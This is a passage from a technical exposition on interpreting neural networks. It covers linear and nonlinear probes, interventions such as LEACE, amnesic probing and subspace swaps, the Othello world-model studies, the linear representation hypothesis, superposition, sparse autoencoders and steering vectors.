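H(T) is the uncertainty about the label before seeing the activation, and H_q(T|R) is the probe's average cross-entropy loss when predicting the label from the activation. The gap between the two sides is due entirely to the probe's errors, so a better probe always gives a better estimate. On this view, the activations encoding the structure and the probe learning the task are the same thing, so it makes no sense to ask which one has happened. Pimentel and colleagues also object that selectivity penalises memorisation, which is a large part of knowing a language.

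The mathematics is right, but a perfect probe would measure a fact about English and nothing about the network, because a standard language model's activations keep all the information in the sentence, as Nikolaou and colleagues later showed. Pimentel and colleagues themselves prove that this consequence follows when no information is lost, and they conclude that research should turn to how easy the information is to extract.

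Their own experiments support that conclusion. They compared a multilingual version of BERT with fastText, which gives each word one fixed vector regardless of context. For each estimate, they trained 50 deep probes and kept the best. BERT's activations identify the word, so in theory they cannot contain less information than fastText's vectors. But in six of the eleven languages, the estimated information about part of speech was lower for BERT. In Turkish, for example, 0.36 bits of uncertainty remained with BERT's activations and 0.23 bits with fastText's vectors. Even with these large probes, the estimates partly reflected how easily a probe could learn from a limited number of examples.

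Simple probes have weaknesses too. We have seen that a linear probe can memorise and, in enough dimensions, fit anything. It can also miss structure that is there. When Hewitt and Liang trained probes to predict which word in a sentence another word depends on, a probe with two hidden layers was right 93.9% of the time, compared with 89.0% for the closest equivalent of a linear probe. If a linear probe fails, the concept is not linearly available, but it may still be present in another form.

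Simplicity does limit how much computing the probe can do. Hewitt and Liang noticed that their nonlinear probe often labelled "Systems" in "Environmental Systems Co." as a plural proper noun, although it is part of a singular name. They suspect that the probe found separate signs that the word was plural and that it was a proper noun, and combined them itself. Pimentel and colleagues reply, correctly, that the nonlinear probe makes fewer errors overall, but this does not settle whether the network or the probe combined the signs. A linear probe can only add up evidence. If it solves a task that requires a nonlinear combination of the network's inputs, such as exclusive-or, an earlier layer must have combined them.

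The right probe depends on the claim being tested. A linear probe suits a claim about linear structure, and a larger probe suits a claim that a layer has lost some information altogether.

### Correlated concepts

None of these safeguards rules out that the probe is detecting a different concept that is correlated with the one we are looking for. For example, advanced learners of a language may write essays on different topics than beginners do, and a probe for proficiency may then detect the topic. Testing the probe on held-out essays from the same collection won't reveal this, because they will have the same bias.

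Testing a probe on a different collection can reveal that it has learned a shortcut. *Multilingual Embedding Probes Fail to Generalize Across Learner Corpora* (2026) tested essay-grading probes with quadratic weighted kappa, which measures agreement between grades and penalises large errors more than small ones. On essays from the training collections, the probes beat a baseline by 0.141 on average. On other collections, this advantage fell by about 70%, to 0.043, which the paper attributes to the probes having learned cues such as language and topic. Such a test can still miss a shortcut that works in both collections. A probe may also do poorly on new material even though its direction is still informative, because the material may shift all the activations and make the old threshold wrong.

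Researchers can also compare the probe with a classifier that uses only the shortcut. *When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves* (2026) probes for moral distinctions between paired texts and requires one of its probes to beat a word-frequency classifier by at least 10 percentage points. Conditional probing is a more general method that gives the probe a known variable, such as the word's identity, and measures what the activation adds.

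Shen, Bentum and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Decodability*, use an encoding probe, which predicts the activations from the concepts rather than the concepts from the activations. They do this partly because the scores of ordinary probes are hard to compare. In wav2vec2, a model trained on recorded speech, ordinary probes identified the speaker with 94.5% accuracy and the speech sound with 70.3%. These are different tasks with different numbers of classes, so we cannot tell from the accuracies which concept does more to shape the activations.

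Shen and colleagues described each moment of speech with five sets of features: acoustics (such as pitch), phonetics (the probable speech sound), the speaker, syntax, and the word itself, for which they used its fastText vector. They then fitted a ridge regression, a linear regression with a penalty on large weights, from all the features to the activation. Its score on held-out data is the unexplained variance,

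UV = SS_res / SS_tot

which is the squared error of the prediction divided by the total variation in the activations. To measure a concept's contribution, they removed its features, refitted the regression and recorded how much UV rose. Because the other features stay in the regression, the rise reflects only what they cannot supply. The speech experiments used about 230,000 pairs of features and activations.

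In the original wav2vec2, and in a version trained further to transcribe speech, removing the acoustic or phonetic features raised UV more than removing the speaker features did, even though the speaker was easy to decode. But in the upper layers of a version trained further to identify speakers, UV rose almost to 1 without the speaker features and barely changed without the phonetic ones. An ordinary probe could still decode speech sounds from those layers with fair accuracy, so a probe can decode a concept that accounts for almost none of the variation.

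The method also bears on whether probes for syntax merely detect words. In wav2vec2 and in BERT, removing the syntactic features raised UV, though less than removing the word vectors did. Shen and colleagues conclude that the models encode syntactic information beyond what the words supply. But a fastText vector describes a word imperfectly, so the syntactic features may partly have made up for what it leaves out.

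Small contributions can also be misleading. If two sets of features were exact copies, removing either would leave UV unchanged, even if the activations depended heavily on what the sets share. Shen and colleagues therefore also removed sets in pairs. They warn that a set's contribution depends on how many features it has and how detailed they are, and that a linear regression may miss nonlinear relations. Variance also doesn't measure importance, since simple concepts tend to take up a disproportionate share of it.

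### Significance tests

A permutation test estimates how often chance alone would produce a score as good as the one observed. We shuffle the labels among the examples, refit the probe, record its score, and repeat this B times. If b of the shuffled scores match or beat the real one, the p-value is (b + 1)/(B + 1). The same formula works with untrained networks in place of shuffled labels. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* points out that 20 random networks are enough to reach a p-value below 0.05, since the p-value is 1/21, or about 0.048, if none of them matches or beats the trained network's score.

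*Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (2026) reports AUROCs between 0.71 and 0.77 for probes trained to detect whether medical answers are correct. With shuffled labels, the average over all layers was 0.488, close to guessing. When only the best layer from each shuffled run was counted, the average rose to about 0.56, and the highest value was 0.622. Anyone who reports a probe's best layer should compare it with the best shuffled layer, because choosing the maximum favours lucky results. The paper concludes that its probes detect correctness rather than spurious structure, but shuffling cannot establish that. Shuffling also breaks the link between the labels and every concept correlated with correctness, so a probe that detected only the difficulty of the question would pass the same test.

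Lee and colleagues describe two studies that apply such tests to linear structure. One found that attributes such as gender, age and occupation lined up with directions in the activations more closely than they did after random re-pairing. The other found that, from the second-to-last layer of two image classifiers, linear decoders could predict properties of photographs, such as an object's size or position, well above chance.

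They see two limits to this approach. First, a test needs a null hypothesis, and nobody knows what the activations would look like without linear structure. Researchers may be able to show, for example, that activations do not follow a bell-shaped Gaussian distribution, but neither would countless nonlinear arrangements. Second, the tests assume particular distributions for the concepts or the activations, and these assumptions are hard to justify beyond the dataset at hand. Lee and colleagues add that researchers cannot rule out a better nonlinear description of the activations if they never try one. Even a result that meets these objections shows only what a probe can read from a layer. Showing that later layers also read it requires interventions on the activations.

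## Does the network use the structure that a probe finds?

Suppose the last hidden layer of a small network that judges reviews has two units. The first, h1, is +1 for a favourable review and −1 for an unfavourable one. The second, h2, is +1 for a film review and −1 for a book review. The network calls a review favourable if 3·h1 + 0·h2 is positive. A linear probe on this layer could tell film reviews from book reviews perfectly, even on new reviews, but changing h2 would not change the network's output because its weight is zero.

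Lee and colleagues argue that research on linear representations often confuses two claims. The first, representation formation, is that a concept can be read from the activation h. This means that, for a given model, layer and dataset, some W and b let Wh + b predict the concept with an average error no larger than a stated tolerance. The second, representation use, is that editing the activation to change the concept's value changes the output to match. Researchers test the first claim with probes and the second with interventions, which edit activations partway through a run, usually by adding a direction, erasing one, or swapping in part of another run's activation.

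### Adding a direction

The simplest edit adds αv to the activation h, where v is a concept direction and α sets the strength, and then runs the remaining layers as usual. In the invented network, a favourable film review has the activation (1, 1). Adding (−2, 0) gives (−1, 1), and the verdict changes to unfavourable. Adding (0, −2) instead gives (1, −1), which a probe would classify as a book review, but the verdict stays favourable.

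This test can give the wrong answer if v also contains a correlated concept. Suppose 80% of the film reviews in our collection are favourable and 20% of the book reviews are. The average activations are (0.6, 1) for film reviews and (−0.6, −1) for book reviews, so the difference of means is (1.2, 2). Subtracting it from (1, 1) gives (−0.2, −1), which the network classifies as unfavourable, so we would wrongly conclude that the network uses the topic.

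An edit can also produce activations that no real input would. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) note in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* that some experiments multiply a concept's value by up to 15. They found that even edits along a single difference of means shifted activations away from their natural distribution. The shift is harmless if it doesn't affect later layers, but it can activate pathways that ordinary inputs never reach. The output may then change as predicted even if the network doesn't use the structure on ordinary inputs.

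### Erasing a direction

Instead of changing a concept, we can remove it and see whether the network gets worse at its task. To erase a direction v, we subtract the part of the activation that lies along it:

h′ = h − ((v·h)/(v·v))·v

Every edited activation then satisfies v·h′ = 0. In the first set of six film reviews from the discussion of the difference of means, v was (4, 1). Erasing v puts all six points on a line. If we measure position along that line by −x1 + 4·x2, the positive reviews are at 0, 7 and 2 and the negative ones are at −1, 6 and 4, so both groups average 3.

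*LEACE* (2023) proves that no linear classifier can achieve a lower average loss than a constant guess if and only if the classes have equal averages. Equal averages are sufficient because, with a convex loss such as cross-entropy, a linear classifier's average loss on a class is at least its loss at the class's average point. If all classes share that point, the classifier does no better than one that ignores its input. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) points out that a linear score can still be useful for ranking when the averages are equal. In the example, the positive review has the higher position in five of the nine possible pairs, an AUROC of 0.56.

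Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, used erasure to test which linguistic properties BERT uses when it predicts words. They trained a linear classifier for a property, projected the classifier's directions out of the activations, and repeated this on what was left until new classifiers did barely better than always guessing the most common label. They then had BERT predict words from the edited activations. As a control, they removed the same number of random directions.

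Before any edit, BERT predicted words with about 94% accuracy. Removing information about coarse parts of speech, such as noun and verb, lowered this to 61.9%, while removing random directions lowered it to only 89.7%. A probe could tell with 85.1% accuracy whether a word began a phrase, but removing that information slightly raised BERT's word accuracy, from 94.00% to 94.21%. Across six properties, the probe's accuracy had almost no correlation with the effect of removing the property.

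In these runs, however, BERT's input included the word it had to predict. When the word was hidden, as it is in BERT's training, removing information about where phrases start lowered accuracy by 0.8 percentage points, compared with 0.3 for random directions. Removing information about where phrases end lowered it by 1.5 points, compared with 0.4. So BERT may make some use of phrase boundaries.

The method also removes a great deal. For syntactic dependencies (the grammatical relations between words), it took out 738 directions from activations with 768 dimensions. Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025), in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, reran three of the tests and compared repeated projection with two gentler methods. Mean projection removes one direction per class, from the average of the other classes to the average of that class.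 LEACE also works from averages but makes the smallest edit that equalises them. The table gives BERT's word accuracy after removal of the property, then after removal of the same number of random directions:

| Property removed | Repeated projection (%) | Mean projection (%) | LEACE (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Syntactic dependencies | 8.7 / 4.7 | 79.5 / 94.0 | 86.8 / 93.7 |
| Fine parts of speech | 14.6 / 4.9 | 65.4 / 93.9 | 71.0 / 94.0 |
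| Coarse parts of speech | 73.0 / 90.2 | 86.9 / 94.1 | 90.2 / 94.0 |

With repeated projection, removing random directions hurt performance more than removing the property did in two of the three cases, so the large drops in those cases are not evidence that the network uses the property. The gentler methods caused smaller drops, but removing random directions with them had almost no effect, so those drops are much more convincing evidence.

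For a concept with two values, LEACE replaces h with

h′ = h − [(u·(h − μ))/(u·d)]·d, where u = Σ⁻¹d

Here d is the difference of means, μ is the overall average, and Σ is the covariance matrix of the activations (assuming it has an inverse). Every point moves along d, as in simple projection, but how far it moves also depends on Σ, through u. This keeps the average squared change as small as possible.

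*LEACE* reran amnesic probing for 18 parts of speech. Its method removed 17 dimensions, while repeated projection removed 360. Repeated projection did the most harm at layer 6 and LEACE at layer 11, although linear probes read parts of speech best from earlier layers. The layer where a concept is easiest to read is therefore not always the layer where removing it does the most harm.

The same paper then erased part-of-speech information from every layer of several larger language models. The prediction loss of LLaMA 7B rose from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte, while random erasure left it at 0.69. The loss of Pythia 12B rose from 0.62 to 3.20. A model that predicted tokens only from their overall frequencies would score 2.66, and losing part-of-speech information alone should not make a model worse than that, so some of the damage probably came from activations unlike any that occurred in training.

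Linear erasure can also miss a concept that the network uses. In the exclusive-or problem, both classes have the average (½, ½), so LEACE would leave all four corners where they are, and two ReLU units could still compute the answer from them. If linear erasure has no effect, the network may still be using the concept in a nonlinear form.

### Did the edit change only what it should?

Canby, Davies and colleagues (2024), in *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?*, tested how reliable these edits are. They gave BERT sentences such as "the boy with the keys … the door" with the verb hidden. The verb should agree with "boy", not "keys". They edited the activations to change the subject's grammatical number, then examined the result with probes trained on separate data.

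Completeness, C, is how close the probe for the subject's number comes to the intended result. Selectivity, S, is how little the probe for the other noun changes, which is not the selectivity that Hewitt and Liang defined. Reliability is 2CS/(C + S), which is high only if both are. These are some of the scores for the final layer:

| Edit | Completeness | Selectivity | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|
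| Erase by repeated projection | 0.33 | 0.78 | 0.46 |
| Move to the opposite side of the linear classifiers | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.83 |
| Best edit using a nonlinear probe | 0.89 | 0.40 | 0.55 |

The first two methods use the same classifiers, so their results differ because of how they use them. Canby and colleagues suggest that erasure is the wrong kind of edit for this purpose. Changing the subject from singular to plural corresponds to a real sentence, with "boys" in place of "boy", but English has no noun without a number. The probes were not trained on activations with the number erased, so erasure's low score may partly reflect the probes' own errors. No method was reliable in every layer. Nonlinear edits did best in layers 1 to 9, and the linear edit did best in layers 10 to 12. *Inference Time Causal Probing in LLMs* (2026) has since used the same measures on Llama-3-8B and Pythia-70M,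 and its new editing method achieved perfect completeness.

### Swapping a subspace between two runs

A third kind of edit takes the concept's new value from another real input. We run the network on a base input and a source input, copy part of the source's activation into the base run, and let the base run finish. If the copied part represents the concept, the output should be what the network would produce if the base input had the source's value of that concept.

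The relevant part may not be a set of individual units. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (Geiger, Wu and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a network that answers "true" only if both inputs are 1. Its two hidden units, h1 and h2, contain the inputs rotated by 20 degrees, and it answers "true" if h1 + h2 is greater than 1.8. The input (0, 1) gives the activation (−0.34, 0.94), and (1, 1) gives (0.60, 1.28).

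Suppose (0, 1) is the base and (1, 1) the source, and we want to copy only the first input's value. The result should be "true". Copying the first unit gives (0.60, 0.94), which adds up to 1.54, so the network answers "false". If we first rotate both activations back by 20 degrees, each coordinate holds exactly one input. Copying the first coordinate and restoring the rotation gives (0.60, 1.28), which adds up to 1.88, and the answer is "true". In general, the edit is

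h′ = Rᵀ[(I − Π)R·h_base + Π·R·h_source]

where R is the rotation and Π keeps only the coordinates we want to copy.

In most networks, nobody knows the right rotation R in advance, so distributed alignment search learns it by gradient descent while keeping the network's weights fixed. The researcher proposes an algorithm that the network might follow, works out how each swap would change that algorithm's output, and trains R to make the network's output match. The score is the share of new swaps for which the two outputs match.

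Geiger and colleagues reached 100% on the task of deciding whether the statements "w equals x" and "y equals z" are both true or both false. They also reached 100% with a language model trained on a logical task, where the proposed variable was whether one word implies another, as "dog" implies "mammal". But further tests showed that, despite the perfect score, the subspace for this variable contained separate representations of the two words rather than the relation between them.

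The search can also produce a false positive. Suppose we add a third unit to the review network that is zero for every real review, and let the output depend on the score 3·h1 + 0·h2 + 3·h3. The direction (0, 1, 1) combines h2 and h3 equally. If we take an unfavourable film review, (−1, 1, 0), and replace its component along this direction with that of an unfavourable book review, (−1, −1, 0), the activation becomes (−1, 0, −1). The score falls from −3 to −6, so the topic appears to matter, but the score changed only because the swap made h3 nonzero. Makelov and others demonstrated this problem in 2023, as Grant and colleagues recount. They also cite a 2025 argument by Sutter and others that, under certain assumptions, a sufficiently powerful nonlinear map could make any network appear to follow any algorithm. Restricting the search to rotations helps but does not rule out every false positive.

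Grant and colleagues add a training penalty that keeps swapped activations closer to natural ones. In a seven-billion-parameter language model, the penalty reduced the difference between the two without making the swaps less accurate.

### The Othello network

In Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on an eight-by-eight board. Each move must trap at least one opposing disc in a straight line between two of the player's own, and the trapped discs change colour. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained an eight-layer language model on 20 million games of random legal moves. Each game was a list of squares, such as C5 or D6. They gave the network no board or rules, and trained it only to predict the next move.

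The trained network's top prediction was an illegal move 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% before training. Memorised games cannot explain this, because Li and colleagues trained another copy without any game that opened with C5, about a quarter of all possible games, and its error rate on the full range of games was still only 0.02%.

They then trained probes to predict whether each square was black, white or empty. Linear probes were wrong at least 20.4% of the time in every layer, little better than their lowest error rate of 26.7% on an untrained network. Probes with one hidden layer were wrong only 1.7% of the time in the seventh layer, compared with at least 25.4% on an untrained network. Li and colleagues concluded that the network represented the board in a nonlinear form.

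To find out whether the network used this representation, they chose one square and adjusted the activations by gradient descent until the nonlinear probe classified the square as having a different state. They repeated the adjustment in each later layer, because those layers otherwise restored some of the original board. They then compared the network's top predictions with the legal moves on the altered board, counting missing and extra moves as errors. Over 1,000 cases, the edit reduced the average number of errors from 2.68 to 0.12. In another 1,000 cases, where the altered board could never occur in a legal game, the average fell from 2.59 to 0.06.

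This result is stronger evidence than a drop in accuracy. An edit that only damaged the network would be very unlikely to produce the right list of moves for a new board, especially one that no game could reach. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) also takes the edits as confirmation that the board representation has a causal role.

Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, showed that the same network's representation was linear after all. They changed the labels from "black", "white" and "empty" to "mine", "yours" and "empty", where "mine" means the colour of the player about to move. Linear probes for black and white were between 62.2% and 75.0% accurate, depending on the layer. Linear probes for mine and yours reached 99% in the middle of the network and peaked at 99.6%.

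If it is Black's turn, "mine" means black, and if it is White's turn, "mine" means white. To recover a square's colour from a mine-or-yours representation, a probe has to compute an exclusive-or with whose turn it is. A probe with a hidden layer can compute this but a linear probe can't, so the nonlinear probes were doing part of the computation themselves. The linear probes' inability to compute it also explains their score. About 53% of squares are empty, so a probe that recognised every empty square and guessed the colour of the rest would be right about 76% of the time.

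A linear probe may therefore fail only because the researcher chose the wrong concept. Nanda and colleagues give the analogy of a hypothetical network that calculates gravity and has a unit whose value is the squared distance between two objects. The unit represents distance nonlinearly, but it is a linear representation of squared distance, the quantity used in Newton's law.

The new labels also made editing simpler. To turn an opponent's disc into the player's own, Nanda and colleagues added the "mine" direction for that square to the activation at each layer, without gradient descent. This cut the average number of errors from 2.72 to 0.10. Adding the "empty" direction to remove a disc left only 0.02 errors. They could also read from the activations whether the latest move had flipped a square. Subtracting the "flipped" direction reduced errors only from 1.69 to 0.49, so this concept affects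 the output, but the edit controls the output less precisely.

The claim that such a network has a "world model" is still open to dispute, partly because the term can mean more than keeping track of the board. Nanda and colleagues themselves found that the board does not explain every prediction. From about the middle of the game, the network often had the right legal moves in an earlier layer than the one where the probes first read the whole board correctly. This was true even when the probes had to be right about only 90% of the board, or only the squares that made the moves legal. They suggest that simpler rules may be enough late in the game, when most squares are full and a larger share of the empty ones are legal moves. But editing the network's representation of the board in these late positions still reduced the errors from 1.99 to 0.11, so the network was still using it.

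*Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025) argued that earlier probing studies had methodological weaknesses and relied too much on small models such as GPT-2. It tested seven families of language model with a different method and found support for the hypothesis. However, *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) found that a linear probe could recover the board even from an Othello network with a single layer, so a network does not need much computation to make the board readable.

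## Are concepts always represented as directions?

In the Othello network, adding one vector to the activations made the network treat an opponent's disc as the player's own. The linear representation hypothesis is that networks represent concepts this way in general. In its most widely used wording, from Elhage and colleagues at Anthropic in 2022, neural networks represent features of their input as directions in activation space. Researchers use this wording for at least three different claims, and evidence for one is often weak evidence for the others.

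### Separability, direction and addition

Take an image z of two objects, and let z′ be the same image with a third object added. A vision model gives them the activations φ(z) and φ(z′). One claim is that two and three are linearly separable. The directional claim is that there is a single vector v for which

φ(z′) − φ(z) = αv

holds for every such pair of images, where the number α can vary from pair to pair. The additive claim is that α is always 1, so that the change has a fixed length as well as a fixed direction.

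Two classes can be linearly separable without a consistent direction between them, and the reverse is also possible. Suppose a network represents handwritten twos at (0, 0) and threes at (1, 4), and photographs of two raised fingers at (0, 5) and three at (1, 1). The line x1 = ½ separates the twos from the threes, but changing two to three moves the digits by (1, 4) and the fingers by (1, −4), which point in nearly opposite directions. Now suppose the representations lie on a single line, with the digits at 0 and 1 and the fingers at 5 and 6. Changing two to three adds 1 in both cases, but no threshold separates the twos from the threes because their order along the line is two, three, two, three.

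*Do vision models know that three is three?* (Sonthalia, Uselis and Oh, 2026) tested the directional claim on 46 vision models and ten changes of concept. Each concept appeared in several kinds of image, which for numbers were handwritten digits, raised fingers, rendered spheres and patterns of dots. Two real images rarely differ in only one respect, so the researchers paired similar images. For example, they matched each image of a two with an image of a three of the same kind, choosing the pairs that minimized the total distance between activations. They averaged the difference in activations over these pairs to get a direction for each kind of image. They then measured the cosine between this direction and the difference for each new pair (1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular), and compared the results with those for random pairs of images.

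Within one kind of image, the cosines beat this baseline in 99.1% of tests. When the direction came from one kind of image and the pairs from another, they beat it in only 52.2%, and the share depended heavily on the concept:

| Change | Tests in which the direction carried over to another kind of image (%) |
|---|---|
| Dog to horse | 99.3 |
| Young to old | 94.6 |
| Clean to dirty | 51.8 |
| Two to three | 46.9 |
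| Dry to wet | 18.3 |

Sonthalia and colleagues suggest that age carries over from faces to hands because the visible cue, such as wrinkles, is the same on both. A handwritten 3 and three raised fingers share no such cue. Earlier studies found that linear probes separate classes well in many modern vision models, so a concept can apparently be easy to read with a linear probe even if the model doesn't represent it as a single direction.

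The 99.1% is weaker evidence than it looks, because the average difference over the pairs equals the difference of means however the pairs are matched. The test therefore does little more than confirm that the two groups have different averages. Two kinds of image can also pass the test without sharing most of a direction. In CLIP, which learned from images with captions, the direction from two to three carried over in all twelve comparisons, but the cosines were between 0.08 and 0.29, compared with 0.51 to 0.74 within a single kind of image. In a model trained on class labels, eight of the twelve comparisons were no better than chance.

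For all ten concepts, models with more consistent directions within each kind of image also tended to share those directions more between kinds. In those models, the researchers could often use a direction from one kind of image to classify images of another kind, after finding the new midpoint from five labelled images per class.

### The strong and weak forms

Lee and colleagues adopt Smith's 2024 distinction between a strong form of the hypothesis, that networks represent all the concepts they use as directions, and a weak form, that they represent some of them that way. A single counterexample refutes the strong form, but nothing can refute the weak form, because its defenders can always reply that the concept in question was not one of those represented as directions. Support for the weak form also doesn't accumulate in the usual way, since a result for one model may not hold for the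 next.

This is why Lee and colleagues want every claim to name a model, a layer, a concept and a dataset. Each of these can change the answer. The Othello network had an excellent linear representation of "mine" but no good one of "black". "Gender" means the difference between "king" and "queen" in one study and a bias in sentences about nurses in another. The best-known theoretical arguments for linear structure apply only to a language model's last layer, yet researchers often cite them to justify linear methods in the middle layers.

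In July 2024, Chris Olah of Anthropic stated the hypothesis more concretely as two tenets, which *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Hewitt, 2026) quotes in full. The first, composition as addition, is that a network represents several concepts at once by adding their vectors. For example, it represents feedback in an informal style as the vector for feedback plus the vector for informality. The second, intensity as scaling, is that a vector's length shows how strongly a concept is present, or how confident the model is that it is present. If a text is probably about Monday but could be about another day, the Monday vector should be shorter than if the text were clearly about Monday.

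### Word analogies

Early evidence for consistent directions came from word analogies, where the answer is the word whose vector has the highest cosine similarity with a sum such as "king" − "man" + "woman". However, GloVe did far worse on BATS, the larger of two analogy tests, than on the smaller one.

The usual scoring also made the test easier by excluding the three input words from the possible answers. If the step from "man" to "king" is short, the result lands close to "woman", and once "woman" is excluded, the answer will be one of its near neighbours, even if the step points the wrong way. Zhang and McCoy (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations*, kept the inputs among the possible answers and still got 99.2% of analogies right, but in small networks that processed sequences of numbers.

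Some relations fit the pattern much better than others. Lee and colleagues describe a 2025 study by Merullo and others that looked for a linear map from the activation for a subject to the activation for an object, a weaker requirement than a single vector. The study found such maps for relations such as country to capital, whose words often occur together in the training text, but not for rarer combinations such as company to chief executive. Earlier work had found that language models learn both kinds of fact well, so a model can learn a fact without representing it in this form.

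Park and others reported in 2024 that the directions for independent concepts, such as gender and language, are perpendicular in the final layer of a language model, given a particular way of measuring angles. This would fit the idea that concepts combine by addition, because changing one concept would leave the other unchanged. But critics pointed out that even random vectors are nearly perpendicular in a space with thousands of dimensions, so the result is weak evidence.

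### Superposition

A space with 4,096 dimensions has at most 4,096 mutually perpendicular directions, and a language model surely needs to represent more concepts than that. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage et al., Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread, September 2022) examines how small networks can represent more concepts than they have dimensions by using directions that overlap slightly.

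Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Understand AI Monosemanticity* gives an example in which two units represent five concepts, including a dog, an apple and a heart. Suppose the five directions are 72 degrees apart, with the apple between the dog and the heart. To read a concept, we take the dot product of the activation with that concept's direction. If only the dog is present, the reading is 1 for the dog and 0.31 for the apple, so a threshold of 0.5 correctly detects only the dog. If the dog and the heart are both present, the sum of their vectors points in the apple's direction. The readings are then 0.62 for the apple and 0.19 for both the dog and the heart, so the network would detect only an apple, which isn't there.

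Such errors become rarer in larger spaces. The cosine between two random directions in d dimensions is typically about 1/√d in size, or 0.016 for 4,096 dimensions. If 50 other concepts are present at full strength, their combined effect on a reading is about √(50/4096), or 0.11, which a threshold can remove. Superposition can thus work well as long as only a small fraction of the concepts occur at once.

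It also makes the concepts harder to find. The directions may not line up with individual units, so one unit may respond to many unrelated things. Researchers can train a probe for a concept they think of, but nobody has a full list of the concepts.

### Finding directions without labels

A sparse autoencoder is a second network that looks for such directions without labels. In its basic form, it turns an activation h into a longer list f and then tries to rebuild h from it:

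f = ReLU(W_e·h + b_e)

ĥ = W_d·f + b_d

Training minimises ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ·Σ f_i, the squared error of the reconstruction plus a penalty that grows with each positive number in f. The penalty makes most of f zero, so the autoencoder learns to rebuild each activation from a few columns of W_d. Each column is a direction, and the matching number in f is its strength. Researchers then look at the inputs for which that number is largest and try to work out which concept the direction represents.

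Bricken and colleagues demonstrated the method in 2023, on the Transformer Circuits Thread, using a one-layer language model with a 512-unit hidden layer. Another group found a direction for words beginning with "w" in a model with 70 million parameters. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) applied the method to Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model, and found directions for security flaws in code, flattery, deception and the Golden Gate Bridge. Strengthening the bridge direction turned the model's answers towards the bridge, so the direction affected the output as well as tracking the topic.

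These successes can't establish Olah's tenets, because the method assumes them. A sparse autoencoder rebuilds every activation as a sum of scaled directions, so it returns a list of directions for any data. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* notes that it can produce plausible explanations even for networks with random weights. *Understanding AI from the Inside* lists other known failures: some directions are never active, some are duplicates, and one concept may split into several. Two autoencoders that start from different random weights can also find different directions in the same network, so it is hard to regard either set as the network's own list of concepts.

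### Circles, helices and magnitudes

Some concepts have a simple shape that a single direction cannot capture. Engels and colleagues (2025) found such shapes with sparse autoencoders. They grouped similar directions, rebuilt activations from one group at a time, and plotted the results. In GPT-2 and Mistral 7B, the days of the week formed a circle in one group's plot, and the months formed a circle in another's.

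No single "next day" vector could produce a circle, because adding it seven times would have to lead from Monday back to Monday, and only the zero vector does that. The step from Monday to Tuesday therefore points in a different direction from the step from Thursday to Friday. Each day is still linearly separable, because a straight line can separate any one point of a heptagon from the other six. To test whether models use the circle, Engels and colleagues asked Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B questions such as which day comes two days after Monday. When they changed the activation's position on the circle, the answers shifted largely as predicted.

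Numbers can have a more elaborate shape. Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) studied how GPT-J, Pythia 6.9B and Llama 3 8B add two-digit numbers. They found repeating patterns in the activations for successive numbers and fitted a linear map from the following list to the activation for the number a:

a, cos(2πa/T), sin(2πa/T), with T = 2, 5, 10 and 100

With a single period T, this list traces a helix, which goes once round a circle every T numbers while rising steadily. The circle with period 2 distinguishes odd from even, and the one with period 10 gives the last digit. When the researchers replaced the real activations with points from the fitted curve, the models kept much of their ability to add. A number is easy to read from a helix, but adding two numbers takes more than adding their vectors, because the cosine of a sum of angles x and y is cos x·cos y − sin x·sin y, and computing those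 products requires a nonlinear step.

Both shapes fit a looser version of the hypothesis, in which a concept can occupy a few directions instead of one. Csordás and colleagues (2024) found a more serious exception in gated recurrent networks trained to repeat a sequence. Recurrent networks read a sequence one item at a time and update a single activation as they go. The smallest networks used the same directions to store the item at every position, but stored each position's item at a different order of magnitude.

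A small example shows why a linear probe cannot read such a code. Suppose the letter A is (1, 0) and B is (0, 1), and the network adds the first letter at full size and the second at one tenth. Then AA is (1.1, 0), AB is (1, 0.1), BA is (0.1, 1) and BB is (0, 1.1). These four points lie on one line in that order, so the second letter alternates along it and no threshold separates the As from the Bs. The network can still recover the second letter if it identifies the first, subtracts it and multiplies the remainder by ten.

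To test this account, Csordás and colleagues learned the scaling factor for each position and used it to swap one stored item for another. The edits worked, which is good evidence that the code depends on magnitude. The result refutes the strong form as a claim about all neural networks, but it doesn't show that large language models store anything this way, because larger recurrent networks learned linear representations for the same task and today's language models have a different design.

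### One vector with four behaviours

Olah's tenets also imply that steering with twice as much of a concept's vector should produce more of the concept, and that steering with the sum of two concepts' vectors should produce both. Hewitt tested both predictions on widely used language models in November 2026.

He found his steering vectors by gradient descent, adjusting each vector until adding it made the model likely to produce a set of example responses, with a penalty for changing the model's predictions too much. He trained one vector to steer the model towards a different task at each of four strengths. One task was to make responses negative in sentiment. At each strength, the vector steered the model towards only one of the four tasks, so changing its length changed the kind of behaviour instead of the intensity. He also trained two vectors that each steered the model towards a different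 task, and their sum steered it towards an unrelated third task.

This is surprising if we think of a direction as having a fixed meaning, but a few ReLU units are enough to make it possible. If s is the strength of a vector, the sum

ReLU(s − 1) − 2·ReLU(s − 2) + ReLU(s − 3)

is 1 when s = 2 and zero when s is below 1 or above 3. A network that contains such a combination responds to the vector only within a limited range of strengths, and another combination could respond to the same vector in a different range.

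Hewitt anticipates the objection that his vectors are unnatural because he searched for them, whereas a difference of means or a sparse autoencoder's direction comes from the network's own activations. He sees no reason to call those more natural. He argues that an average of activations in a high-dimensional space is also an odd object, and that vectors found by gradient descent steer better while preserving the quality of the text. He invites anyone who thinks the distinction matters to define naturalness in a way that excludes his counterexamples, and he accepts that such a definition may exist.

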